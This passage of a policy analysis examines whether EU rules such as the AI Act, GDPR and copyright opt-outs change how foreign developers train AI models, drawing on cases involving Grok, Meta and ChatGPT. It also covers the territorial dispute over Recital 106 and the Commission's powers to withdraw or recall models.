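Reputation can add to the cost of a separate version. Bradford argues that some companies can't risk appearing to treat other customers less well than Europeans. If customers' reaction cost the company 1% of its profit outside the regulated market, the threshold for worldwide compliance would rise only from 6.25% to 7.25% for a pre-training rule. For a post-training rule it would rise from 0.125% to 1.125%, nine times as high. Reputation therefore matters most when a separate version is cheap. Customers will react only if they notice the difference, and they are more likely to notice a refused request than a filtered dataset. The Centre for European Reform observes that a company can also harm its reputation by extending a rule that annoys users. One of its examples is Meta, which made a paid version of Facebook and Instagram to comply with EU data protection law but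 had not offered it outside Europe.

Profit from internal use weakens the regulator's position further. Suppose the company's own use of the model for research and programming is worth another 16. If the company also used the compliant model internally, worldwide compliance would cost 36*d*, and the threshold would fall from 6.25% to about 3.1%. The regulator can still withhold only 4, and it can withhold nothing from a developer that earns all its money from internal use.

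### Sceptics and defenders

Almada and Radu expect the AI Act to have a limited Brussels effect with an unwelcome side effect. The Act protects fundamental rights through product-safety law, which works best for harms that engineers can measure. If companies everywhere treat compliance with the Act as proof of responsible development, they may adopt the EU's procedures without the values behind them and give less attention to the harms the Act covers badly. For example, a developer might improve its scores on the tests that regulators ask for and neglect a form of discrimination that no test measures.

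Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, doubts that the EU will set the global standard. He argues that AI's risks are much less certain than those of earlier digital technologies, that a few large companies may not come to dominate the AI market, and that the Act is largely procedural. He expects something closer to "experimentalist governance", in which governments try different approaches, watch the results and copy selectively from each other.

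The point about procedure is the strongest reason to doubt that the Act will change training, because a duty to assess risks can spread to every office of a company without changing its datasets. The point about concentration is less convincing for the largest models, since few companies can pay for the biggest training runs. Crum also notes that regulation can help companies by making customers trust their products, which could support the Brussels effect. If customers value compliance enough, *d* is negative and the company complies everywhere without any threat.

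The Centre for European Reform replies to pessimists that companies that threaten to leave Europe usually change their minds quickly, and that EU-only models are undesirable because models improve with more data and user feedback. The second argument is good for pre-training, but it doesn't apply to a company that trains one model on all its data and adds a European layer at the end.

About a year later, the Centre for European Reform was more guarded. Its *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) says that the effect is under pressure and that companies increasingly withhold new services from Europeans, though it still counts Europe's imports of digital services among the effect's main drivers. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* reports that some American companies made Europe-only versions of their products, but says it may be too soon to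 dismiss the effect.

*Brussels Defect Instead of Brussels Effect* (Kullas, Küsters and Spiegelhalter, 2026), a survey of companies about EU rules in general, found that the Brussels effect is real and shows up in product specifications, but is not a reliable competitive advantage. A product specification is closer to a model's behaviour than to its pre-training, so the survey is weak evidence about whether EU rules change the most expensive development choices.

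### Why smaller markets have less leverage

Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, warn that companies may leave the UK if it requires anything they do not already do, and consider a Brussels effect more likely than a "London Effect". To see why, suppose that the market in the worked example is a smaller country that brings the developer a profit of 0.8 instead of 4. A separate pre-trained model costs 1, more than the whole market is worth, so the developer will never build one. It will comply worldwide if *d* is below 4% and otherwise leave. If a rule cuts profit by 10%, the developer would build a compliant model for the larger market but withdraw from the smaller one.

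A larger fine doesn't help. A penalty of 3% of worldwide turnover is still 1.2, and a company that expected to pay it would leave the market and give up the 0.8 instead. But the smaller country can still regulate behaviour, because a post-training layer costs only 0.02 and the company would stay and comply for any *d* up to 97.5%.

UK companies also depend on the larger EU market, which the Centre for European Reform says is by far the most important destination for British services exports. The Centre notes that the UK has avoided digital rules that are incompatible with the EU's, and that the UK's competition regulator "emerged bruised" after taking a tougher line than Brussels on Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision.

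Ritchie and colleagues recommend that the UK build on what developers already do, including their international safety commitments and the EU's requirements for the most powerful models. A company that already meets an identical EU rule pays almost nothing extra to meet the British one, so it has no reason to leave. The UK would gain its own power to enforce those standards, which would matter if a company abandoned its voluntary commitments or the EU relaxed its rules. Unless one of those things happened, British law would change little about how these companies train their models.

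## What have developers changed when foreign rules touched their models?

In the documented cases, developers have mostly changed whose data they train on, when they release a product in Europe, or what they publish about it. No case clearly shows a developer retraining a finished model for customers worldwide because of a foreign rule, and none shows a change of architecture.

Most of the cases come from the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, whereas the AI Office has had its enforcement powers for only four months. The GDPR requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for any use of personal data. It can therefore apply as soon as a developer starts training on Europeans' posts or messages, long before the model reaches the market.

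| Case | What changed | Where the change applied |
|---|---|---|
| Plans to train on private messages, 2026 | Planned training data | Not stated |
| X's training of Grok on public posts, 2024 | Training data | Data from people in Europe |
| Meta's training on public posts, 2024–25 | Training data for nearly a year, then notices, objection rights and safeguards | Data from people in Europe |
| Italy's order on ChatGPT, 2023 | Notices, age checks and a way to opt out of training | Italy or all of Europe; some notices elsewhere |
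| Grok's images of real people, 2026 | Outputs | Partly everywhere, partly by location |
| Apple's AI features and some Meta and Anthropic models | Release date, or no release | EU, sometimes also the UK |
| Signing the Code of Practice | Written commitments | No known change in training |
| Meta's refusal to sign the Code | Nothing known | None |

### Italy's order on ChatGPT

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) sets out the conditions for its return. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data, check users' ages, and let people correct or erase false statements about themselves. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, rely instead on their consent or its own "legitimate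 interest", and let people object.

None of these conditions required OpenAI to retrain the model. OpenAI couldn't have done so in the less than three weeks it had anyway, since even the small Olmo 3 model took 47 days to pre-train.

Italy's Garante lifted its ban on ChatGPT at the end of April. The change most relevant to training was a form that let all Europeans, not only Italians, keep their chats out of the training data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reports that OpenAI also gave some of the new information to people outside Europe. The Italian order therefore changed the service across Europe and slightly elsewhere, though the changes were mainly to its notices.

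It is hard to know how much of this OpenAI would have done anyway. The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023) mentions that the company had recently begun to let users exclude their data from training. Customers worried about confidentiality might have wanted that option even without the ban. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2023) noted that nobody had settled whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for collecting the data it had already trained on, or whether it would delete that data on request.

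In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The court found that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI at all, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the case the only final GDPR enforcement action in Europe over the launch of generative AI, and credits the temporary ban with the changes to ChatGPT. The ban, which cost OpenAI access to one country for about four weeks, seems to have influenced the company more than the fine, which came 19 months later.

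### Training on Europeans' posts

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) leads GDPR cases against companies with European headquarters there, including X and Meta. In May 2024 X began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. The DPC told the Irish High Court that X had refused to stop or to postpone the next version of Grok, according to The Irish Times' *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved* (2024). On 8 August the DPC asked the court for an urgent order under a power it had never used before.

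X suspended the training the same day. In September it made the commitment permanent and agreed to delete the European posts it had collected for Grok between 7 May and 1 August and not use them. The reported terms include nothing about any model already trained on the posts, and deleting posts doesn't remove their influence from a trained model's parameters. In August the judge had said that X already seemed to be using the data to train the first version of Grok, according to a statement from the Data Protection Commission (2024).

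The effect on Grok may have been tiny. X's lawyer said that less than 0.001% of European users' public posts had gone into training, according to The Journal's *X gives undertaking to High Court to temporarily cease processing data*. If X's own figure is right, Grok would have been almost the same without the posts, and X gave up very little by making the promise. X still opposed the orders the Data Protection Commission (DPC) was seeking as "draconian" and warned that they might stop it from running the platform in Europe. The settlement did not resolve whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and the DPC opened an inquiry into that question in April 2025.

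Meta's interruption was longer, lasting from June 2024 to May 2025. After intensive talks with the DPC, it paused a plan to train language models on public Facebook and Instagram posts by adults in Europe. By the time it resumed, the Cross-Border Data Forum reports, Meta had introduced clearer notices, an easier way to object, a process for removing identifying details from the data, and filters on the model's output. Any model Meta trained during the pause presumably didn't use those posts.

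The pause also affected other developers. The DPC used the time to ask the EU's data protection authorities for a joint opinion on training with personal data, which they adopted in December 2024. Developers planning to train on Europeans' data then no longer had to guess how each national authority would approach the question.

Both X and Meta kept one model for everyone and left out one group's data. This option, which the earlier worked example did not include, is far cheaper than pre-training a separate model, provided that other data can replace what is missing. It slightly changes the model that Americans use but does not protect them, because the company can still train on their posts. Any loss in quality probably affects mainly Europeans, since the model is trained on less material containing their languages and local references.

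### Private messages and AI agents

The best evidence of a foreign regulator changing a training decision in advance comes from December 2026. On 4 December, the Data Protection Commission (DPC) reported that several technology companies had planned to train models on data from private messages, obtained through AI agents that users connect to their email or messaging accounts. In *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the regulator says it obtained "clear commitments" that this training will not happen. Several companies also committed not to train on especially sensitive data, such as health records.

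This case differs from the Grok case because the regulator acted before training, when the companies could still change their plans easily and had no model to repair. The DPC does not name the companies, however, or say whether the commitments cover users outside Europe. Even a commitment limited to European accounts would protect some people elsewhere, since a message sent from Boston to Dublin is also stored in the recipient's account. This information comes from the regulator that obtained the commitments, and others have no obvious way to check that the companies keep them.

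X may be one of the companies. According to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a Politico report, X confirmed in November that, after a request from the DPC, it had suspended training on information its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people.

Such early interventions are part of the normal work of the Data Protection Commission (DPC). *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (DPC, 2026) describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with the regulator before launching them in Europe, so that it can influence their design. Between 2021 and 2025, the DPC dealt with about 180 AI products and services from companies such as Google, Apple, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The DPC (2026) says most of these discussions ended in recommendations.

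The recommendations seem to have concerned notices more often than datasets. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* that 72% of the decisions from this process involved transparency. The figure doesn't measure how many companies followed the advice, or how many of them changed a product outside Europe as a result.

### Models and features withheld from Europe

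A developer can also leave its model unchanged and release it late, or not at all. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these releases, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all. For the UK, the figure was 7%.

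Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. For example, the licence for Llama 3.2 (2024) excluded EU residents and companies from the versions that could interpret images, but not from the text-only versions. This fits GovAI's finding that models for images, audio and video seemed to face higher regulatory barriers than models for text.

GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay. It tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law, and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages. The 68 cases apparently count a model twice if it was late in both markets, since 11% and 7% of 375 are about 41 and 26, which add up to roughly 68.

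Companies' public explanations are weak evidence of their motives. The policy institute CEPA reports that Google, Apple and Meta delayed AI products in Europe, and that many European policymakers suspected them of doing so to make a political point. The companies said they were being prudent and cited several EU laws. Both motives could explain the same delay. A company that isn't ready to launch also has a reason to blame the regulator, because that embarrasses the regulator instead of the company.

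The UK had fewer delays than the EU, although its data protection law is broadly similar and its market is smaller. By the reasoning in the worked example, a developer facing identical rules in both would abandon the smaller market first. GovAI attributes the EU's additional delays to more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. If this is right, uncertainty about a rule can keep a product out of a market even when the rule itself would not.

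Most release delays are weak evidence that a developer changed how it trained a model. For example, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, then the most capable model available, as a web app in the EU 71 days after its American release. European programmers could use it through the API from the first day, so the delay probably had to do with offering the app to consumers and not with how Anthropic had trained the model.

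Delays have become less common, and GovAI found no publicly released model that came late to the EU or UK in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests that companies have expanded their compliance departments and have more reason to sell everywhere, or that regulators have made the rules clearer. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release, but its data end before the AI Office could enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

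The study covers models from four companies, not including Apple. The Centre for European Reform cites Apple's decision not to offer its AI services to EU consumers as a sign that the EU may have pushed its influence too far. This too was a delay, since Apple brought the features to European iPhones in spring 2025.

### Grok's images of real people

In January 2026, after users had made sexualised images of real people with Grok, X said it had stopped the chatbot from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This change applied to all users worldwide. X also said it would use people's location to block them from generating such images, but only where the images are illegal.

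It is hard to credit any one regulator. The Data Protection Commission (2026) announced an inquiry into the images on 17 February, after X had acted, and the AI Act's ban on systems that produce such images applied only from December. Governments elsewhere, including California's, had also pressured X, and the damage to its reputation alone might have been enough to make it act.

Outsiders also can't tell whether X retrained the model for the worldwide restriction or only put a filter around it, because users see the same refusal either way. The block by location needed no retraining, because the same model can serve every country while the software around it checks where the user is.

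### Who signed the Code of Practice

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code. They include large American developers as well as France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere. Meta and the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek are not on the list.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security, saying that it "supports AI safety", according to The Standard's *Musks xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. The two chapters it didn't sign, on transparency and copyright, deal most directly with training data. xAI therefore didn't commit to the Code's methods on those subjects, but the AI Act's duties still apply to it.

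Meta refused to sign any part of the Code in July 2025. According to PPC Land, Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that the Code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Meta has the same duties under the Act as its competitors, and nothing public shows that it changed its training because of the Code or its refusal to sign. It had, however, paused training on Europeans' posts when the DPC objected. The DPC could go to court to stop the use of the posts, while signing the Code was voluntary.

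Signing the EU code of practice doesn't prove that a developer changed its models. The European Commission acknowledged in its *General FAQ* that signatories might need time to implement the measures fully. Developers also had practical reasons to sign. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

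Some signatories were already doing part of what the Code includes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all published frameworks for managing severe risks before the Code existed. CSET judged that the Code goes far beyond industry practice, which suggests that these companies still had work to do, but most of it would be in testing, security and documentation.

The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Ireland, checked the public summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, it reported that most providers named well-known sources such as Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, without saying which version they had used. The archive changes regularly, so a reader can't tell which pages the model was trained on. A summary like that would not show whether the developer had removed anything because of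 European law.

### Whether users elsewhere get the same protection

A test of the Brussels effect has to compare how a company treats people inside and outside Europe. Jens Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022) did this for the GDPR by examining the privacy policies of American online services. It found that many services promised Europeans protections they did not extend to Americans. This is evidence against the idea that treating users differently is too expensive, at least for privacy, where a company can often decide which protections to apply by checking a user's location.

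Several of the largest companies followed at least parts of the GDPR worldwide, according to the Centre for European Reform. But when EU competition authorities made Microsoft offer Windows without its own media player and made Google change how it listed shopping sites, both companies limited the changes to the EU.

AI developers also write different terms for different places. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that the GDPR dominates the EU-related content of developers' policies, and that California's privacy law is the US law they mention most. Anthropic has separate disclosures for Canada. Under Meta's terms, users must not upload images of Illinois or Texas residents unless they are legally authorised to consent on those residents' behalf. That clause makes the user responsible for complying with local law and requires no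 change to the model.

Privacy policies are an imperfect measure because they record what a company promises, not what it does. A developer might apply one procedure to everyone's data but describe it differently in each region to satisfy local lawyers. Or it might make the same promises everywhere but handle objections carefully only where a regulator is likely to check.

The Thomson Reuters Foundation's count of companies that cite the AI Act is even weaker evidence of what companies do. American companies were the largest group from outside the EU, according to The Brussels Times, but some of them may mention the Act only because they sell in Europe. Evidence of a Brussels effect would have to show that these companies changed something for customers outside Europe.

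### No known change of architecture

No documented case shows a foreign rule changing a model's architecture. Meta's safeguards come closest to a technical redesign. They remove identifying details from the data and filter the model's output, but neither step requires changing the network.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because hardly any law asks for a change of architecture and companies rarely explain why they rejected a design. An engineering team might drop a design because its reasoning would be hard to justify to the AI Office, and outsiders would see only the design the team chose instead. If the AI Act ever causes such a change, the first evidence may be in a developer's technical documentation, which the public can't read.

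## Can copyright law govern training that happens abroad?

Copyright law mostly can't govern foreign training, because each country's law covers only copying on its own territory. The AI Act is meant to close this gap by requiring developers that sell in the EU to respect rightsholders' objections wherever they train. Of the Act's duties for general-purpose models, this one comes closest to controlling which data developers use for pre-training. Lawyers disagree about whether the requirement works, and the EU Court of Justice has not ruled on it.

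### Where the copying happens

Developers copy works when they download books and web pages, and again when they clean the text and feed it to the model. *Location Is All You Need* (Rättzén, 2024) explains that this copying infringes copyright unless an exception allows it, and that exceptions differ widely between countries.

Copyright is territorial. A French novelist has separate rights in France, the United States and elsewhere, and each covers only copying done in that country. João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, explains in Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* that if a developer does all the copying outside the EU, EU countries' copyright laws don't apply to that copying, even if the developer later sells the model in Europe. If a company copied the novelist's book only in Virginia, the novelist would have to rely on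 American law.

In the United States, the outcome depends on whether the training is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took and the effect on the work's market. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (Kochetkov, 2026) describes how American courts have so far divided on AI training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal court in California held that training on lawfully obtained books was fair use, but that acquiring pirated copies and keeping them in a central library was not. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a court in Delaware rejected the fair use defence because the use was commercial and not transformative, and because a market existed for licensing training data.

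The EU has a statutory exception instead. Article 4 of its 2019 copyright directive lets companies with lawful access to works copy them for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns and other information). Rightsholders can opt out, and for online material they can do so with a machine-readable notice.

Suppose a developer buys a French publisher's books and trains on them even though the publisher has opted out. The copying would fall outside the exception if it happened in Lyon, but in Virginia it might be fair use if the court followed *Bartz*, because fair use doesn't depend on the owner's permission.

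Rättzén calls this a loophole, since a developer could train in a permissive country and sell the finished model in stricter ones. Stability AI, which makes image generators, relied on the same principle when the photo agency Getty Images sued it in the English High Court. Stability argued that even if it had trained on Getty's pictures without permission, it could not have infringed copyright in the UK because the processing and hosting had taken place elsewhere. Getty had also sued in Delaware, but most photographers can't afford cases in two countries.

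Rättzén had not seen any developer move its training for this reason by 2024. The leading American companies do not need to, because training in the United States already puts them outside EU copyright law.

### A condition for selling in Europe

Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for identifying and respecting opt-outs. According to Recital 106, this requirement applies wherever the copying for training takes place, so that no provider gains an advantage in the EU by "applying lower copyright standards than those provided in the Union".

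The duty depends on the sale in Europe, not the copying in Virginia. The EU's slaughter rules for imported meat work similarly.

It also changes who can enforce the rule. Quintais's policy brief *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality* (2025) contrasts the Act's public-law duties with copyright, which individual rightsholders enforce themselves. If the French publisher has no copyright claim over the Virginian copying, it can complain to the AI Office, but a breach of the Act wouldn't by itself entitle it to damages for infringement.

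### The dispute over Recital 106

Quintais first objects that a recital can't impose this duty. The EU Court of Justice has consistently held that recitals can't directly create rights or duties, and Article 53(1)(c) doesn't mention copying outside the EU. In his Wolters Kluwer post, Quintais therefore argues that Recital 106 extends the article instead of explaining it.

Quintais's second objection is that the duty is circular. The article requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, but that law doesn't cover copying in Virginia, so a developer that trained there has arguably not broken it. He finds it odd to punish a company for failing to comply with rules that did not apply to it.

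Defenders of the recital reply that it sets a condition for entering the EU market. The lawyer Abbamonte, whom Quintais cites, derives the condition from Article 2(1), which applies the Act to providers that sell in the EU, wherever they are established. On this view, the EU is only refusing to let companies profit in Europe from ignoring opt-outs that their European competitors must respect, without declaring the copying in Virginia unlawful.

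This reply has more support in the article than Quintais acknowledges. Article 53(1)(c) applies to every provider and mentions the opt-outs separately. On his reading, it would require very little of a company that did all its copying in the United States, although such companies build most of the leading models. A court may use a recital to choose between two readings of an ambiguous article, which is different from creating a duty from the recital alone. But the article would still have a purpose on Quintais's reading, because it would cover copying in the EU. The outcome probably depends on whether the judges consider the article ambiguous.

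Quintais's 2025 brief was part of a project supported by Meta and Google, which would both benefit from a narrow reading. The brief states that he worked independently, and he had already made the same argument in his November 2024 post.

Other scholars have tried to connect foreign training to EU territory. Eleonora Rosati argues that EU law can cover the copying if it is essential to a model that people use in the EU. Quintais rejects this because EU copyright law and the AI Act both treat training a model and selling it as separate acts. Alexander Peukert suggests applying Article 53(1)(c) when the developer scraped websites on servers in the EU. Quintais thinks ordinary copyright law would already apply in that case, since scraping those servers is a clear link with EU territory.

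Peukert's test would protect many European publishers without regulating purely foreign conduct. However, it depends on where a website keeps its files, so it would exclude a Parisian newspaper that rents servers in Virginia and protect an American blog with a server in Frankfurt. The test also wouldn't help much if the developer got its text from an intermediary. Common Crawl, for example, isn't a model provider, so the AI Act's copyright duties don't apply to it. A developer that uses the archive may have no reliable way to find out which pages had an opt-out when Common Crawl collected them.

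### What developers may do anyway

The earlier worked example implies that an opt-out rule should spread worldwide, because it applies to pre-training and leaving out some websites might reduce the model's value only slightly. But the rule would be hard to enforce. Kochetkov notes that rightsholders can't inspect the training data and that the public summary is their only routine source of information. Many published summaries are too vague to show whether a developer respected a particular opt-out.

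The first draft of the Code of Practice, from November 2024, took what Quintais calls a "voluntary extraterritoriality" approach. Signatories would agree to sell in the EU only models that had complied with EU copyright law throughout their development, and to check whether suppliers of datasets had respected opt-outs. Quintais prefers this to relying on the recital, because a company may promise more than the law could require. But such commitments bind only the companies that make them, and Meta and xAI declined to sign the final Code's copyright chapter.

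According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also intend to respect a shared signal that a website's content should not be used for AI training. The signal would appear in robots.txt, a file in which website owners list what automated crawlers may collect. If crawlers obey it everywhere, a publisher in Ohio gets the same protection as one in Lyon. EU law may have encouraged these plans, though developers also want to avoid lawsuits in the United States.

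Rättzén worries that developers will face conflicting laws if more countries extend their copyright rules abroad, as Brazil has indicated it will. But opt-outs are easier to combine than many other rules, because a developer can satisfy several countries by leaving out every work that any of them protects, as long as no country requires it to include one. The developer would then have a smaller dataset and would have to read opt-out notices in several formats.

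### *Like Company v Google*

The EU Court of Justice's first case on generative AI might have settled part of this question, but its facts are poorly suited to it. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, runs a free news site about Lake Balaton. In July 2023 it reported that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to an aquarium there. A user later asked Google's Gemini chatbot to summarise the article, and the summary included a pool, with its dimensions, that the article never mentioned (Rijo, 2026, *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*).

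The press publisher Like Company sued Google in Budapest, claiming that Google had trained Gemini's models on its articles and reproduced the articles in Gemini's answers. Its claim rests on the right that the EU gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court referred four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two of them about training. *Do AI models dream of dolphins in Lake Balaton* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2025) called the legality of training the "billion-euro question" but its connection with the facts of this case "spurious at best". *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) urged the Court to be cautious.

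An advocate general is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the Court before the judges deliberate. The CJEU's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), summarises the advice Maciej Szpunar gave in that role on 3 November. He recommended that the judges reject the two training questions as hypothetical because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. In his view, training isn't an "online use" of a press publication anyway.

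He nevertheless added that the text and data mining exception generally permits training on protected works. Cornelißen reports two limits: developers may not use obviously illegal sources, such as pirate libraries, or bypass technical barriers, and they must respect machine-readable opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt as an opt-out and thinks a website's terms of use might also be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

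If the judges agreed, European and American law would differ less in practice than the dispute over Recital 106 suggests. *Bartz* also allowed training on lawfully obtained books but not keeping a library of pirated ones. The main difference would be the treatment of opted-out works, although American law could still become stricter if more courts follow *Thomson Reuters*.

*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) also considers whether EU law can protect works against training outside the EU. Szpunar treats this as one of the hypothetical questions, on which he warns that some of his views are provisional, and the judges can decide the case without answering it. AFP's *IA* (2026) reports that the judgment should come within about six months of the opinion and that the Court usually follows its advocates general. The Court could therefore rule by May 2027 without settling whether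 EU law can protect works against foreign training.

Szpunar finds no territorial obstacle to applying the press publishers' right to answers from Gemini, a chatbot that retrieves current web pages to answer questions about the news. According to the CJEU, he thinks Gemini may infringe the right if it gets around a barrier such as a paywall, or if its answer copies an article's expression so closely that the user no longer needs the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts in an article.

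Rättzén suggests that governments may have to regulate outputs if they can't close the loophole for training abroad without intruding on other countries' sovereignty. Google could comply with such a rule by changing how Gemini retrieves pages and words its answers, without retraining the model. The rule would protect a newspaper against a chatbot that replaces it, but it wouldn't help a novelist who objects to the training itself and whose sentences never appear in an answer.

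### A copy inside the model

Foreign training could come under EU copyright law without any extraterritorial rule if the finished model contained a copy of a work. Someone who downloaded the weights in Paris would then be making a copy in France. Quintais's 2025 brief lists as an open issue how far models memorise protected content and when memorisation counts as an unauthorised reproduction.

The argument is strongest for works that a model can reproduce almost completely, such as the Harry Potter novel that Llama 3.1 70B memorised. Relying on it would therefore protect a few famous works much better than the millions of others in the training data.

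Whether a European copyright claim can reach the model also depends on how the developer releases it. Published weights cross the border whenever a European downloads them. If the developer keeps the weights in Virginia and offers the model through an API, only the answers reach Europe. A developer worried about this kind of claim could keep its weights on American servers, remove repeated passages from its data so that the model memorises less, or filter long quotations, all while still training on the books.

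### Treating a model like an imported product

Patent law has faced a similar problem. An inventor may patent a process, such as a new way of making a drug. If the patent covered only use of the process at home, a competitor could make the drug abroad and import it. Rättzén notes that international patent treaties harmonised, several decades ago, how far a country's patent law may reach imported products made by a patented process. The patent owner can't shut down the foreign factory but can act against its products when they are imported.

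A copyright version would treat the model as the product and the copying as the process. A court in Paris would ask whether the same copying would have infringed copyright if done in France. If so, selling the model in France would infringe too, even if the training was lawful in Virginia. Rightsholders could then sue directly instead of relying on the AI Office and a disputed recital.

Rättzén thinks such a rule may require changes to the international copyright treaties. The EU could act alone, but a treaty would answer the objection that it was imposing its law on others. The United States would have little reason to agree to one if its developers benefit from the current arrangement. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reported that the European Commission planned to review the 2019 directive in 2026. That review would at least give legislators a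 chance to replace the recital with a clear article.

The analogy is weaker on proportion, because a patented process may account for the whole drug, while a single book accounts for almost none of a model. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, or about one part in 45 million of the 5.93 trillion tokens used to pre-train the smaller Olmo 3 model. If one novelist could keep the whole model out of France, the threat of doing so would be worth far more than the book's contribution. A right to payment would avoid this problem, though someone would have to set the price. Either version would also require proof that the developer used the book, and statistical tests for this are still unreliable.

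### Opt-outs that come too late

A developer can easily respect an opt-out before pre-training by not collecting the work or by deleting it from the dataset. After pre-training, the developer would have to repeat the run without the work. Suppose a newspaper adds an opt-out notice to its website in March, but the developer collected its articles in January and began pre-training in February. The January copying may have been lawful, because the newspaper had not yet objected. The newspaper could argue that the developer must respect the notice in any later training run, because that run makes new copies, but this argument would affect only future models.

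If the notice was already there in January, the developer has no such excuse, but the remedy is still difficult. Repeating the pre-training of the largest Olmo 3 model would cost about $2.3 million at the earlier rate of $2 per chip-hour, and a run with a hundred times as much computing would cost about $230 million. A court or regulator would probably hesitate to require retraining for one newspaper, but it might consider doing so for a developer that had ignored every opt-out.

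Each of the cheaper remedies is incomplete. A filter can stop the model from reciting the articles, but it doesn't remove what the model learned from them. Compensation pays the publisher but doesn't respect its refusal. Deleting the articles from the dataset only keeps them out of later models, as with the European posts that X agreed to delete after it had apparently begun training Grok.

The most practical order would require the developer to exclude the work from its next pre-training run. Developers replace their models regularly, so this would cost them little more than checking the opt-outs properly in the first place. The order would also give them a reason to keep dated records of the notices their crawlers found, which the AI Office could request before the run begins if the Act lets it intervene that early. But until the replacement arrived, the developer could keep selling a model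 trained on works whose owners had opted out.

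## What can a regulator do when a foreign developer does not comply?

A regulator can fine a foreign developer, take its model off the local market, or order it to reduce the model's risks. These measures work only if the developer has customers, staff or money within the regulator's reach. The EU can therefore put heavy pressure on OpenAI or Google, but very little on a company that earns and owns nothing in Europe.

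### The steps in the AI Act

According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce those on AI systems. If requests for documents don't resolve a problem, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. When the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. The offer could cover training in more detail than the Act does, because the developer knows what it can change.

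*Article 93* also allows the European Commission to request that a provider meet its baseline duties (such as documentation and a copyright policy), mitigate a systemic risk, restrict the model's supply in the EU, withdraw the model, or recall it. Although these are called requests, the Commission can fine a provider that refuses.

The power to require mitigation is the one most likely to affect training. Article 93 doesn't limit the kind of mitigation, so the Commission could in principle ask a developer to retrain a model. But it must first evaluate the model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level. Even then, the developer may be able to satisfy the Commission by adding a filter instead of retraining.

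For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as stopping further supply, and recall as getting back or disabling what customers already have. It does not define either term separately for models. A developer that offers its model only through an API can do both by switching off European accounts.

In an emergency, the European Commission can take interim measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. It needs only a "prima facie finding of an infringement" and an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety. The July 2026 regulation on the Commission's procedures allows these measures. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

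In September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said publicly that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026), who reports the statement in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers a recall unlikely. Uuk reports that three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, have since urged EU leaders to support the full range of sanctions, up to fines and removal from the market.

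### Fines and who can collect them

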